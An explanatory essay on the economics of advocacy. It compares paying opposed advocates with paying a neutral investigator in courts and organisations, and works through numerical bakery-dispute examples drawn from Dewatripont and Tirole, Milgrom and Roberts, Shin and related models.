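# The economics of advocacy: when paying opposing sides reveals more truth than paying a neutral investigator

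## Advocates and neutral investigators: the two arrangements compared

The economics of advocacy is the study of how a decision maker who lacks the facts should pay other people to find them. In the two main arrangements, either two opposed parties each build a case and the decision maker chooses between them, or a single neutral investigator looks for evidence on all sides. Economists began to model the choice between these arrangements in the 1970s, mostly with courts in mind, because courts in English-speaking countries leave the search for facts largely to the opposing parties, while courts in continental Europe give the judge a larger part in it.

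Suppose a fire destroys a bakery. The owner blames a faulty gas valve in the oven and claims $100,000 from the manufacturer, who blames poor maintenance. In an American court, each side hires a lawyer who has a stake in the result. The owner's lawyer takes a third of any award and nothing if the claim fails. Each lawyer finds an engineer, questions witnesses and demands documents from the other side, and the judge decides the case from what they present. In a continental court, at least as textbooks describe it, the judge directs the search for evidence as well as deciding the case. The judge reads the claim, concludes that the valve is the central question, appoints an engineer, and calls for the manufacturer's test report and the bakery's service log. The judge and the engineer earn the same whichever side wins.

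### Ideal types and real courts

Economists work with idealized versions of these two courts. In the adversarial procedure, opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a passive judge decides the case from it. In the inquisitorial procedure, the judge, or an official working for the judge, controls the search for evidence. An advocate earns a reward when the decision favours the side they were assigned. A neutral investigator has no assigned side and must look for evidence on all sides.

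Parisi (2002) points out in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* that the two procedures also differ in timing. Common-law lawyers collect far more evidence than they use, because they gather it before they know what will matter at trial and the court may refuse anything they disclose late. A continental judge holds several hearings, tells the parties which points remain unclear, and can drop a line of inquiry once another finding makes it irrelevant.

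Real courts combine the two arrangements. Geoffrey Hazard and Michele Taruffo, scholars of comparative procedure whom Parisi quotes, concluded that both civil-law and common-law systems rely on the facts the parties present, because civil-law judges depend heavily on the parties for evidence and common-law judges can start their own inquiries but rarely do. In French criminal procedure, an examining magistrate must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt, but handles only a small minority of cases. Parisi therefore treats procedure as a continuous variable, the weight a court gives to evidence it has obtained itself.

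The choice between advocates and a neutral investigator also arises outside courts. Tirole (1993) remarks in *The Internal Organization of Government* that the ministry of labour defends wage earners, the ministry of industry promotes industry, and the ministry of the environment protects the environment, but no ministry has the mandate to maximise social welfare. Legislators speak for their own districts, and management and unions openly represent different interests within a firm. A company weighing a takeover can ask one team to argue for it and another to argue against it, or ask one analyst for a balanced memorandum. A regulator setting an electricity price can listen to the utility and a consumer advocate, or commission its own cost study.

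The term "neutral investigator" has different meanings in the literatures on courts and organisations. Lawyers who write about inquisitorial procedure usually mean a judge who both investigates and decides, while Tirole means an agent who investigates and reports to somebody else. Either may search too little, but only the agent can hide a document from the person who decides, and he may do so if his pay gives him a reason.

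### The concepts that the models use

Many of the models start from hard evidence, which the judge can check once someone shows it. Its holder can withhold it but cannot forge it. The manufacturer's test report is hard evidence if an outside laboratory signed it and the judge can call the laboratory. Concealment means withholding evidence that one has found, and it is often proper in court. In Tirole's example, nobody expects a defence attorney to reveal facts that would help the jury but hurt the client.

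Falsification is the distortion or invention of evidence, usually at a cost. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, by Emons and Fluet, assumes that each party will falsify evidence in its own favour if it gains by doing so. If all evidence is hard, the judge can trust every document presented and need only worry about missing ones, but if falsification is possible, the judge must also doubt the documents presented.

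A decision-based reward depends only on the decision, not on the evidence that someone found. Tirole's practical reason for using one is that people can rarely describe information in a contract before they have it. The bakery's owner cannot promise a fee for "the document that proves the valve was faulty" without knowing whether such a document exists or what it looks like, but can promise a fee for winning, because anyone can see who won. Tirole admits that he overstates the point, since insiders do remember who made a good case, and making one helps a person's career.

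The status quo is the decision the judge makes when there is no evidence, or when the evidence on the two sides cancels out. For example, a government dividing money between two regions splits it equally if it learns nothing about either, and also if it learns that both have excellent claims. A reward based on the decision must therefore pay an investigator who did no work the same as one who worked hard and found that both claims were excellent. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, base their argument for opposed parties on this problem.

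Rent is expected pay above the cost of the effort it buys. Suppose a search costs the bakery's lawyer $1,000 in time and raises her chance of winning from 20 to 60 per cent. A fee of $2,500, payable only on a win, is just enough to make her search. She expects $1,500 less the $1,000 cost if she searches, and $500 if she does not, so her rent is $500 either way. The client has to leave her this rent because she sometimes wins without searching. Rent in this sense differs from "rent-seeking", a phrase critics of the adversarial procedure often use, which means spending resources to capture an existing prize instead of making anything new.

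A rational judge would use Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The American judge and legal scholar Posner uses it in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* to describe rational decisions about facts. Suppose there are 100 disputes like the bakery's, and the valve is faulty in half of them. Every manufacturer has tested its valve with a test that is right four times in five, and it shows a clean report but conceals a bad one.

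| | Manufacturer shows a clean report | Manufacturer shows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Valve sound (50 disputes) | 40 | 10 |
| Valve faulty (50 disputes) | 10 | 40 |

Before the judge sees any evidence, the probability of a fault is 50 per cent. After a clean report, it falls to 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent: (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2.

When the manufacturer shows nothing, a naive judge, who takes evidence at face value, leaves the probability of a fault at 50 per cent. A sophisticated judge reasons that a manufacturer with a clean report would have produced it, and arrives at 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. The accuracy of her estimate depends on how well she knows what the manufacturer could have shown. If half of all manufacturers, with sound and faulty valves alike, never test at all, then those who show nothing include 30 with sound valves and 45 with faulty ones, and the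 probability of a fault is only 60 per cent.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if neither shows anything decisive, and placing it well can partly make up for a judge's lack of sophistication. If a naive judge decides the disputes in the table and the bakery bears the burden, the manufacturer wins every time, and the judge is right in 50 disputes (40 with a report and 10 without). If the manufacturer bears the burden instead, the same judge is right in 80, as many as the sophisticated judge. Demougin models courts whose rulings should encourage people to take care, and finds a related use for the rule. When parties may distort the evidence and the court stays passive, both good and bad patterns of behaviour can sustain themselves, and instructions on the burden of proof help steer everyone to a good one. A court with a more active role in the inquiry does not need these instructions.

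### Four yardsticks

Any such arrangement should be assessed separately on how much evidence people find, how much of it they disclose to the judge, how often the judge decides correctly, and how much the arrangement costs. Authors who disagree about which procedure "reveals more truth" are often measuring different things. Tirole, for example, studies only the creation of information. He assumes that whoever decides will make the best use of it, which he acknowledges is a strong assumption.

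The bakery case shows that an arrangement can do well by one yardstick and badly by another. Suppose the manufacturer's engineer, working hard for his client, finds a crate of cracked valves from the same batch in a warehouse where nobody else would have looked. The search was excellent, but the manufacturer's lawyer withholds the finding, and the judge wrongly rejects the claim. Now suppose the court appoints its own engineer instead. He examines the burnt oven for an afternoon, notices nothing odd and faithfully reports everything he saw. Disclosure is complete and the bill is small, but he doesn't find the crate, and the judge makes the same mistake.

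Accuracy can also change while the evidence stays fixed. In the table above, the manufacturers find and disclose the same reports whichever judge presides, yet the number of correct decisions ranges from 50 to 80. More evidence need not improve the decision. In *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*, Zywicki makes this point against those who count facts. If the key witness turns up early under either procedure, ten more statements to the same effect cost money without changing the decision.

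Zywicki weighs accuracy against cost using a framework that has been standard in law and economics since the 1970s. The best procedure minimizes the combined cost of wrong decisions and investigations. Twenty-five detectives would probably solve a murder more reliably than one, but the other twenty-four are needed on other cases. Courts accept more mistakes over speeding tickets than over murders because the penalty is small and a full trial is expensive.

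Which procedure costs more depends on whether the level of justice is held fixed. Zywicki considers it obvious that the adversarial procedure costs more to run. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the social cost of reaching a given level of justice is always lower under the adversarial procedure. Both claims can be true, because parties who spend freely may obtain more justice than an official would provide. Comparing total costs cannot show whether the additional justice is more than anyone needs.

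### From Fuller to Tullock and Posner

Before economists modeled the question, Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, defended the adversary system on psychological grounds. He argued that a judge who investigates alone soon settles on a theory of the case and interprets later evidence in light of it, whereas two advocates keep the question open until the judge has heard both. His argument concerns how well the judge uses evidence, so it would hold even if advocates found nothing that an official would have missed.

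Economists shifted the argument to incentives. From the 1970s onwards Gordon Tullock, an economist best known for his work on rent-seeking, argued that the adversary system is more expensive and less accurate than the inquisitorial system of continental Europe, because one of the two sides is always paying to mislead the court. This put him at odds with most scholars of law and economics, who lean towards the view that the common law is efficient, according to Biser (2014) in *Law-and-economics*. Posner (1988) replied to Tullock in *Comment*. By Parisi's account, Posner argued that the parties should shape a lawsuit because they bear its costs and benefits. He also argued that an inquisitorial system would give judges more power and enlarge the public sector, and he doubted that courts would perform any better under it. Posner (1999) later granted that the inquisitorial system looks more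 economical at first, but warned that this impression may be wrong.

Neither man had much data. Zywicki quotes Tullock's admission that his belief in the greater accuracy of European courts was not an estimate from real figures. Zywicki concludes that reasoning alone cannot settle the dispute, because some of the extra spending in adversarial courts uncovers facts, some of it hides them, and nobody knows the proportions. He would still put the burden of proof on defenders of the adversary system, since it costs more. That seems fair as far as total spending goes, but it leaves open what the cheaper procedure fails to find.

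The debate has produced four positions. Dewatripont and Tirole hold that two advocates search harder than one neutral investigator when pay can depend only on the decision. Hyun Song Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), formally defended rivalry between informed parties, in which each side has reason to reveal what the other wants to hide. Tullock and those who follow him reply that neutral investigators waste less money and distort less evidence. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the investigator's neutrality and find that neither arrangement is always better.

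## The case for advocates: outcome pay gets both sides investigated

Dewatripont and Tirole argue for using opposed advocates because they cost less to motivate than a single investigator. If pay can depend only on the decision, two advocates will search one side each for no more than the cost of their effort. Getting one person to search both sides costs more, and sometimes no reward will do it. Tirole presented a simple version of the argument, needing only a few lines of algebra, in a 1992 lecture at Oxford that drew on his early work with Dewatripont.

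### The model

There are three possible decisions: A, B and the status quo. In one of Tirole's examples, A is an energy policy that leans towards nuclear power and B one that leans towards coal. The bakery dispute also fits, provided both parties can be at fault. A is then a ruling that the manufacturer pays for the whole loss, B a ruling that the bakery bears all of it, and the status quo an equal split. Proof of a faulty valve favours A, and proof of poor maintenance favours B.

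Searching for evidence on one side takes effort K, which nobody but the searcher can observe. The search finds evidence with probability x, regardless of what happens on the other side. Anyone who doesn't search finds nothing. The judge chooses A if she sees evidence only for A, B if she sees evidence only for B, and the status quo if she sees both or neither. For now, she sees all the evidence that anyone finds. One paymaster, such as a government, hires everybody, and the decision matters enough to justify both searches. The only question is how to get both done for as little pay as possible.

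*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) models x as the product of two probabilities. Each side has a good case with probability α, and a search proves a good case with probability q but never proves a bad one, so x = αq. With α = 0.5 and q = 0.6, x is 0.3. An unsuccessful search is then weak evidence that the case is bad, because the chance that the side has a good case is still 0.2/0.7, or about 29 per cent.

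This affects how the judge should rule, because she can make three kinds of mistake. Beniers and colleagues call it "inertia" when she keeps the status quo although one side deserved to win, "extremism" when she picks a side although the status quo was right, and "misguided activism" when she picks the wrong side. Suppose she has seen proof of a faulty valve, and the search for poor maintenance has failed. Ruling for the bakery is then wrong 29 per cent of the time, and splitting the loss (the status quo) is wrong the other 71 per cent. She should rule for the bakery as long as extremism is less than two and a half times as harmful as inertia. With no evidence at all, she should keep the status quo if picking the wrong side is more than twice as harmful as inertia.

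### What two advocates cost

The paymaster hires one person to look for evidence for A and promises a fee, w, if the judge chooses A and nothing otherwise. He makes the same offer to a second person for B. Suppose B's advocate searches. If A's advocate does nothing, the judge never chooses A and he earns nothing. If he searches, A wins when he finds something and his opponent doesn't, which happens with probability x(1 − x). Searching pays if

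x(1 − x)w ≥ K, so the smallest sufficient fee is w = K/[x(1 − x)].

He collects this fee with probability x(1 − x), so his expected pay is exactly K, the cost of his effort, and he earns no rent. The bakery's lawyer in the earlier example earned a rent because she won one case in five without searching. An advocate in Tirole's model can't win without searching, because the judge never rules for a side that has shown nothing. The arrangement also doesn't depend on the advocates trusting each other. If A's advocate suspects that his opponent is idle, he expects to win with probability x instead of x(1 − x) if he searches, so he has more reason to work.

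Let x = 0.3 and K = 1, with amounts in, say, thousands of dollars. Each advocate wins with probability 0.21, and so needs a fee of about 4.76. The expected payment is 1 per advocate, or 2 in total.

### What one investigator costs

Now the paymaster hires a single investigator and wants him to search both sides. The paymaster pays him w if the outcome is A or B and nothing if it is the status quo, because the investigator can bring about the status quo by not searching. The table shows the four possible results of searching both sides when x = 0.3, along with the fees each arrangement requires.

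| What the searches find | Probability | Decision | Fee to A's advocate | Fee to B's advocate | Fee to a lone investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for A only | 0.21 | A | 4.76 | 0 | 8.33 |
| Evidence for B only | 0.21 | B | 0 | 4.76 | 8.33 |
| Evidence for both | 0.09 | Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.49 | Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The investigator compares three plans. Doing nothing earns him nothing. Searching one side earns him xw − K, because whatever he finds goes unopposed. Searching both sides earns him 2x(1 − x)w − 2K. The full search beats the half search if

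2x(1 − x)w − 2K ≥ xw − K, which simplifies to x(1 − 2x)w ≥ K.

The smallest sufficient fee is therefore K/[x(1 − 2x)]. At x = 0.3 that is 1/(0.3 × 0.4), or about 8.33. He collects it with probability 0.42, so his expected pay is 3.5. His effort costs 2, so his rent is 1.5.

For the investigator, a second finding cancels the first. Suppose he has looked for a faulty valve in 100 disputes and found one in 30. He keeps his fee in those 30 if he stops there. If he goes on to look into the maintenance, he finds fault with it in 9 of the 30, the judge splits the loss, and he gets nothing for those 9. In the other 70 disputes, where he found no fault in the valve, the maintenance search earns him a fee in 21. Over the 100 extra searches he gains 21 fees and loses 9, a net gain of 12. An advocate who does the same searches gains 21 fees and loses none of his own.

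As x rises towards one half, the second search cancels fees nearly as often as it earns new ones. At x = 0.5, the chance of a fee is 50 per cent whether the investigator searches one side or both. At x = 0.6, the second search lowers that chance from 60 to 48 per cent. When x is one half or more, no fee, however large, can make the investigator search both sides, but the two advocates will still do so for an expected total payment of 2.

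Tirole's algebra favors the investigator in one respect, because it assumes he chooses between one search and two before he knows what either will find. An investigator who learns the result of one search before starting the next will stop as soon as he finds something, whatever the value of x, because any further discovery can only cost him his fee. Real investigations usually proceed one search at a time, so a lone investigator on decision-based pay would look into the maintenance only after failing to find anything wrong with the valve.

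The argument doesn't require the advocates to believe in their causes. They start out as neutral as the investigator, and become advocates because each has one side to investigate and a fee that depends on the outcome for that side.

### What the result rests on

The result depends heavily on the assumption that pay can depend only on the decision. If the paymaster can pay for the evidence itself, he offers K/x for each piece. At x = 0.3 that is about 3.33, paid three times in ten, so the expected pay for each search equals its cost of 1. The investigator no longer minds if his second find cancels his first, because he is paid for both. He searches both sides for an expected total of 2, the same as two advocates cost, and Tirole points out that having one agent or two then makes no difference.

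The case for replacing an investigator with two advocates is therefore weaker in organisations that are better at recognising and rewarding good evidence. An employer who works with the same analyst for years, for example, can see whether his memos cover both sides and promote him accordingly.

The argument also depends on both sides being able to have real evidence. In the bakery case, the valve can be faulty and the maintenance poor, so the investigator risks finding evidence of both. If the parties instead dispute only whether the valve was faulty, and only one side can have decisive proof, his findings never cancel out. The probability of a ruling is then 0.3 if he searches one side and 0.6 if he searches both, so a fee of 3.33 is enough and his expected pay is 2, the same as for two advocates. Findings can cancel out again if evidence can mislead, as with a valve test that is right four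 times in five. But the argument is strongest where both sides can be partly right, as in disputes over budgets, public policy and shared blame.

The investigator's rent of 1.5 also depends on a rule that pay can't fall below zero, which Beniers and colleagues adopt from Dewatripont and Tirole. If he could buy the job for 1.5, his incentives would be unchanged and the paymaster's expected bill would drop to 2. Charging this entry price helps only while x is below one half, because above that the second search lowers his chance of a fee whether or not he paid for the job.

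With these qualifications, the paper supports a narrower claim than people often take from it. Dividing the task between advocates helps because it gives each one a goal that his own success in finding evidence can't undo. This matters when whoever pays them can't reward evidence directly and strong evidence for both sides is common. In the model, advocates aren't naturally more diligent, and competition itself doesn't produce the result.

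### When the searchers can hide what they find

So far, the judge has seen all the evidence found. If a lone investigator can conceal evidence and finds both a faulty valve and poor maintenance, he will show the judge one, discard the other and collect his fee. Tirole concludes, surprisingly, that when x is above one half, a lone investigator searches more if he is free to disclose or conceal what he finds.

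This is because a second find no longer hurts the investigator. He earns his fee whenever he finds anything, so searching the other side raises his chance of being paid by x(1 − x), and a fee of K/[x(1 − x)] will make him do it. An advocate's fee is the same, but the investigator collects his more often. The next table gives the expected cost of having both sides searched when K = 1.

| x | Two advocates | Investigator who must disclose | Investigator who may conceal | How often he conceals a find |
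|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.11 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.25 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3.50 | 2.43 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 6.00 | 2.67 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2 | impossible | 3.00 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 2 | impossible | 3.50 | 36% |

When evidence is rare, the arrangements hardly differ. At x = 0.1, a neutral investigator costs an eighth more than two advocates and seldom has anything to hide. The difference grows as evidence becomes easier to find. At x = 0.6, letting the investigator conceal evidence gets both sides searched, but in 36 disputes out of 100 the judge rules for one party when she should have split the loss. Searching both sides still prevents some mistakes. If the investigator looked only for evidence against the manufacturer, the judge would make the same 36 mistakes, plus another 24 in which he found nothing and the bakery's poor maintenance never came to light.

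Forcing the investigator to disclose everything is the better rule for a file that already exists, but under that rule he may never look into the other side. This is a stark case of a general conflict that Stephenson describes in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*. Rules that make good use of information once somebody has it can weaken people's reasons to obtain it, and a designer with only a few crude tools can't get both right. Stephenson complains that scholars of public law usually take what each official knows as given, when officials have to work to know anything and the institution affects whether they bother. Stephenson credits a 1971 article by Gordon Tullock with an early statement of the underlying problem, that officials gain less from research than society does. Tullock saw no real solution to it.

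Concealment by advocates causes a different kind of error. An advocate who searches only for his own side may still come across evidence for the other, and he has no reason to disclose it. In Tirole's examples, the ministry of the environment learns that pollution is costly to curb, and the ministry of energy learns that nuclear power will be expensive. In the bakery case, the manufacturer's engineer searches the wreckage for signs of neglect, finds none, and notices a crack in the valve. If the bakery's engineer has missed the crack, the judge sees no evidence and splits a loss that the manufacturer should have borne. The status quo survives because one side is hiding evidence and the other has found none. Tirole's terms for this include "immobility" and "excessive balancing". He expects a lone investigator to produce the opposite error, too many one-sided decisions, because the investigator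 hides one of two conflicting findings to show that he has been working. Block and Parker later tested the prediction about the status quo in the laboratory.

Tirole offers this as a sketch of a fuller analysis, and advocates who hide evidence can also cause one-sided decisions. Suppose the manufacturer's engineer finds both the crack and a neglected service log. He shows only the log, and the bakery, whose engineer has found nothing, loses a case that should have ended in a split. Which mistake is more common depends on x. If chance finds are rare and unrelated to the rest of the search, the engineer who spots the crack has also found something for his own side with probability x. At x = 0.3, hiding the crack wrongly preserves the status quo in seven cases out of ten and wrongly favours the manufacturer in three. When x is above one half, most of the mistakes are one-sided. Tirole's prediction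 about advocates is therefore most reliable where evidence is hard to find, whereas a lone investigator's concealment always leads to a one-sided decision.

An opponent can also limit manipulation. Palumbo's *Optimal Duplication of Effort in Advocacy Systems* builds on Dewatripont and Tirole's model and concludes that advocates of special interests monitor each other, which leaves less room for manipulation than there is with non-partisan agents. She finds this monitoring preferable to penalties for detected manipulation or a separate agency that watches a non-partisan investigator. A watchdog agency needs its own incentive to investigate thoroughly, whereas the bakery's lawyer gains directly by exposing what the manufacturer has hidden. The drawback is duplicated cost when both sides' engineers examine the same valve.

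### Searching in turn

Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates earn no rent because each searches once, without learning about the other's progress. Beniers and colleagues give them two periods to search and let each see the other's findings after the first, a small change that makes advocates expensive.

With α = 0.5 and q = 0.6, as before, a first search succeeds with probability 0.3. If it fails, the chance that the side has a good case falls from 50 to 29 per cent, and a second search succeeds with probability 0.29 × 0.6, or about 0.17. An advocate who searches again after a failure finds evidence with probability 0.42 over both periods.

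Suppose the bakery's engineer proves in the first period that the valve was faulty, while the manufacturer's engineer finds nothing. The best result the manufacturer can still get is the status quo, an equal split. If its engineer earns nothing for that result, he will stop searching. To keep him at work, the paymaster must offer him K/0.17, or about 5.83, for the status quo. But the status quo also results when both engineers stay idle, so each could earn 5.83 for doing nothing. To keep an engineer searching when neither has found anything, the fee for an outright win must be twice as large, about 11.67.

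Under these fees each engineer can expect to earn 5.83. He always searches once, and searches again in the 70 per cent of cases where the first search fails, so his effort costs 1.7 on average and his rent is about 4.13. Expected pay for both engineers is 11.67, against a total effort cost of 3.4.

Beniers and colleagues propose that the advocates search one after the other. The bakery's engineer searches first and earns 4.76 if the bakery wins. The paymaster then looks at what the first engineer found and writes the manufacturer's engineer a contract based on it. If there is proof of a faulty valve, the manufacturer's engineer gets 3.33 for bringing the judge back to an equal split. If there isn't, he gets 3.33 for winning outright. In both cases he can earn his fee only by finding evidence, so pay for the decision works as pay for evidence. Neither engineer earns a rent, and the expected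 bill is 2.

To get this saving, the paymaster limits each side to one period of search, which lowers its chance of finding evidence from 0.42 to 0.3. He can restore the full search by giving each side two periods in turn, but that doubles the time to a decision. Some rent then returns, about 0.75 for each engineer, because a fee large enough to keep an engineer searching after one failure overpays him if he succeeds in the first period. By the same formulas, the rent is also 0.75 if both engineers search at the same time and neither learns what the other has found until the end. A paymaster who could keep each engineer from learning the other's findings would therefore save as much as he does by making them take turns, and reach a decision in half the time.

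Beniers and colleagues show that both advocates would put off their work if the paymaster tried the more obvious remedy of starting with cheap contracts and improving the offer to the losing side halfway through, once its opponent has found something. The improved offer has to be generous enough to motivate someone who has already searched once and failed, so an advocate who saves his first search for the second period can earn the same fee with a better chance of success. The paymaster can avoid this by making the second offer to a third person who had no part in the first round, though that person may lack the experience the others have built up.

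In most European countries, the spending ministries first make their cases for more money, and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut. Beniers and colleagues treat this as their leading example of investigating in turn, though other explanations also fit. They mention a model by Rotemberg and Saloner in which a firm that favours its existing product line asks the sales department for evidence in favour of a new product, and asks the production department to respond only if the sales department finds some. This order avoids a pointless search. A court with only two possible verdicts has the same reason to hear the claimant first, since a claim without evidence needs no reply.

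### Advocates who care who wins

The advocates discussed so far work only for money, but lawyers, campaigners and ministers often also want their side to win. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, examines how this benefits the person who hires them. It finds that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones, especially under advocacy, and that the decision maker prefers opposed partisans to the other arrangements. The analysis also covers contracts that base pay on the information an agent provides as well as on the decision. In Tirole's model, such contracts make one investigator as good as two advocates, so personal conviction is a separate reason to hire opposed parties.

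In the example above, if each advocate would give up 2 of his own money to see his side win, the fees can be lower. At x = 0.3 he needs a total stake of 4.76 in winning, and his preference already supplies 2 of it, so a fee of 2.76 is enough. The expected bill for both advocates falls from 2 to 1.16, which is less than their effort costs them. If a lone investigator has the same preference for A, the paymaster can cut his fee for A to 6.33 but still has to pay 8.33 for B, so the expected bill falls only from 3.5 to 3.08. Opposed advocates save the paymaster twice as much because their preferences lower the fees for both sides.

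In this example, advocates who believe in their cause are no more tempted to hide evidence than those who don't. The temptation depends on an advocate's total stake, which is his fee plus what his conviction is worth to him, and the paymaster cuts a believer's fee until that total is again 4.76. A believer is more tempted only when his conviction is worth more to him than the whole fee would have been, because the paymaster can't then bring his stake back down to 4.76 by paying him less.

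### The investigating judge

Tirole's investigator reports to somebody else, but in an inquisitorial court the person who controls the search may also decide the case. Decision-based pay then fails, because a judge who earned 8.33 for ruling in favour of either party would do so immediately, without searching. Her superiors have to reward something else, or pay her a flat salary and rely on her conscience.

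A neutral investigator in a criminal case has three tasks: to look for evidence of guilt, to look for evidence of innocence, and to reach the right verdict. Most rewards that encourage one of these discourage another. If convictions bring promotion, she will search hard for guilt, neglect evidence of innocence, and be somewhat inclined to convict on weak evidence. Promotion for acquittals would have the opposite effect. Penalties for verdicts that a higher court overturns may discourage her from searching thoroughly for either kind of evidence, because the higher court sees mainly what is in the file. A witness whom nobody looked for is unlikely to come up on appeal, while a witness who complicates the case gives the losing side something to argue about.

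A flat salary doesn't distort any of the three tasks, but it doesn't reward them either, so how much evidence the judge collects depends on how much she minds being wrong. The parties will often mind more. Suppose the judge in the bakery case already has proof of a faulty valve and is deciding whether to investigate the maintenance. The search would take $1,000 worth of her effort and has a 30 per cent chance of saving her from a mistaken ruling. If avoiding a mistake is worth $2,000 of effort to her, the search is worth $600, so she doesn't make it. For the manufacturer, proof of poor maintenance would cut its loss from $100,000 to $50,000. A 30 per cent chance of that is worth $15,000, so the manufacturer searches.

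This comparison favours the parties only if their stakes lead them to find evidence rather than hide it. The $50,000 at stake gives the manufacturer a reason to send its engineer to look for the service log, but also a reason to hide the report on the cracked valve. The salaried judge has no reason to hide it. Whether private stakes reveal more evidence than they conceal therefore depends on how easily each party can expose what the other hides. Shin's model of informed rivals addresses part of that problem.

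## The case for rival disclosure: each side reveals what the other hides

The manufacturer in the bakery case has a reason to hide the report on its cracked valve, and the bakery has a reason to expose it. The argument for rival disclosure builds on that opposition. It concerns how much of what the parties already know reaches the judge, leaving aside what they spent to learn it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They concluded that a shrewd and well-informed judge may not need competition, while for a naive judge competition alone is generally not enough.

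### How suspicion makes a single party disclose

Suppose only the manufacturer has evidence, and the judge can divide the loss in any proportion. The valve's share of the blame is 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, each equally likely, so the manufacturer should pay between nothing and $100,000. An internal report gives the true share. The manufacturer can show or withhold the report but cannot alter it, and the judge knows the report exists.

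If every manufacturer withheld its report, the judge would do best to order the average payment, $50,000. A manufacturer that owes nothing, or only $25,000, would then gain by showing its report. Once the judge expects these manufacturers to disclose, she infers that a silent one owes $50,000, $75,000 or $100,000, which averages $75,000. Now the manufacturer that owes $50,000 gains by showing its report too. The average among those still silent rises to $87,500, so the one that owes $75,000 also discloses. Only a manufacturer that owes the full $100,000 has no reason to disclose, so the judge orders any silent manufacturer to pay that amount and gets every case right, even though nobody opposes the manufacturer.

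Economists call this chain of reasoning unravelling. The judge only has to assume the worst about anything the party leaves out, and make sure the party knows she will. She doesn't have to work through the steps in court.

For this result, Milgrom and Roberts require the judge to be strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and what the party wants. A judge who has never heard of batch pressure tests can't count a missing one against the manufacturer. If she doesn't know which side a witness favors, she can't tell whether his silence conceals proof that the valve was faulty or proof that it was sound, so she doesn't know which assumption is the worst.

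The chain stops early if half of all manufacturers have no report, whatever their share of the blame, as with the untested valves in the earlier example. Manufacturers that know they owe $75,000 or $100,000 can then hide among those that know nothing. Silent manufacturers owe about $60,700 on average, so the judge orders each of them to pay that amount. A manufacturer that knows it owes $50,000 still shows its report, but one that knows it owes $100,000 saves more than $39,000 by staying silent. Manufacturers that owe nothing but have no report to prove it also pay $60,700.

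The cost of presenting evidence can also stop the chain. In the earlier case where every manufacturer has a report, if putting it before the court costs $15,000 in lawyers' and experts' fees, the manufacturer that owes $75,000 would save only $12,500 by showing it. It therefore stays silent, as does the one that owes $100,000, and both pay $87,500. An informed opponent doesn't help here, because the bakery would have to spend $15,000 to prove that a manufacturer owes the full $100,000 and would gain only $12,500.

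Emons and Fluet (2019) study a model with such reporting costs and find that some information is never revealed, even though informed parties compete. The decision maker may do better by committing not to listen to one of the parties. She can also gain by committing to a decision rule that she would rather abandon after seeing the evidence.

### Why a naive judge needs opponents

If the judge is naive and starts from an equal split, a manufacturer that owes $75,000 or $100,000 withholds its report and pays $50,000. If the bakery also has a copy, it shows the report when the valve's true share is above one half, and the manufacturer shows it when the share is below one half. At exactly one half, neither needs to. The judge gets all five cases right, even though she never considers why a party kept quiet.

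The argument also works for a file of many documents, some helping each side. Suppose the judge is about to make an award that differs from the one she would make after reading the whole file. If the award is too high, the manufacturer gains by showing her the whole file, and if it is too low, the bakery does. The award can therefore stay wrong only if the side that would gain from correcting it lacks the proof.

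Opposition matters more than the number of parties. Suppose the firm that assembled the oven joins the case as a second defendant. It knows about the crack, but it fitted the valve without checking it, so it shares the manufacturer's interest in blaming the bakery's maintenance. If the bakery doesn't know about the crack, the naive judge hears from two informed firms and still doesn't learn about it. Milgrom and Roberts therefore rely on competition to protect a naive judge only when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or when the judge is trying to serve the parties themselves.

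Rival disclosure also requires both opponents to know the facts, and in many disputes they don't. The bakery's owner knows how often he cleaned the oven, but the manufacturer has the test results and the complaints from other customers. American lawyers can narrow this gap by demanding documents. But when the report on the cracked valve comes out this way, the disclosure is partly due to the lawyers' power to demand it, since rivalry gives them only the motive to use that power.

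### Shin's argument from the burden of proof

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin compares an arbitrator who hears from two opposing parties with one who investigates for himself. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, describes this as a choice between two pieces of biased information and one piece of unbiased information. In Shin's model, the parties may have no proof, but any proof they do have is hard evidence. He finds the adversarial procedure strictly superior, even though he assumes that the investigating arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. Under that procedure, he explains, the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof, and so learn something even when neither party proves its case.

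A simplified example, which is not Shin's own model, shows how this can happen. The valve is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and the judge must rule for one side. The manufacturer keeps good records and can prove that a sound valve is sound with probability 0.8. The bakery has only the wreckage and can prove that a faulty valve is faulty with probability 0.4. Neither party shows evidence against itself. In 100 disputes, the results are as follows.

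| | The side in the right proves its case | Nobody proves anything |
|---|---|---|
| Valve sound (50 disputes) | 40 | 10 |
| Valve faulty (50 disputes) | 20 | 30 |

In 40 of the 100 disputes the judge sees no proof, and in 30 of those the valve was faulty. She should therefore put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, ruling for the bakery unless the manufacturer proves that the valve was sound. She is then wrong in 10 disputes, an error rate of 0.10.

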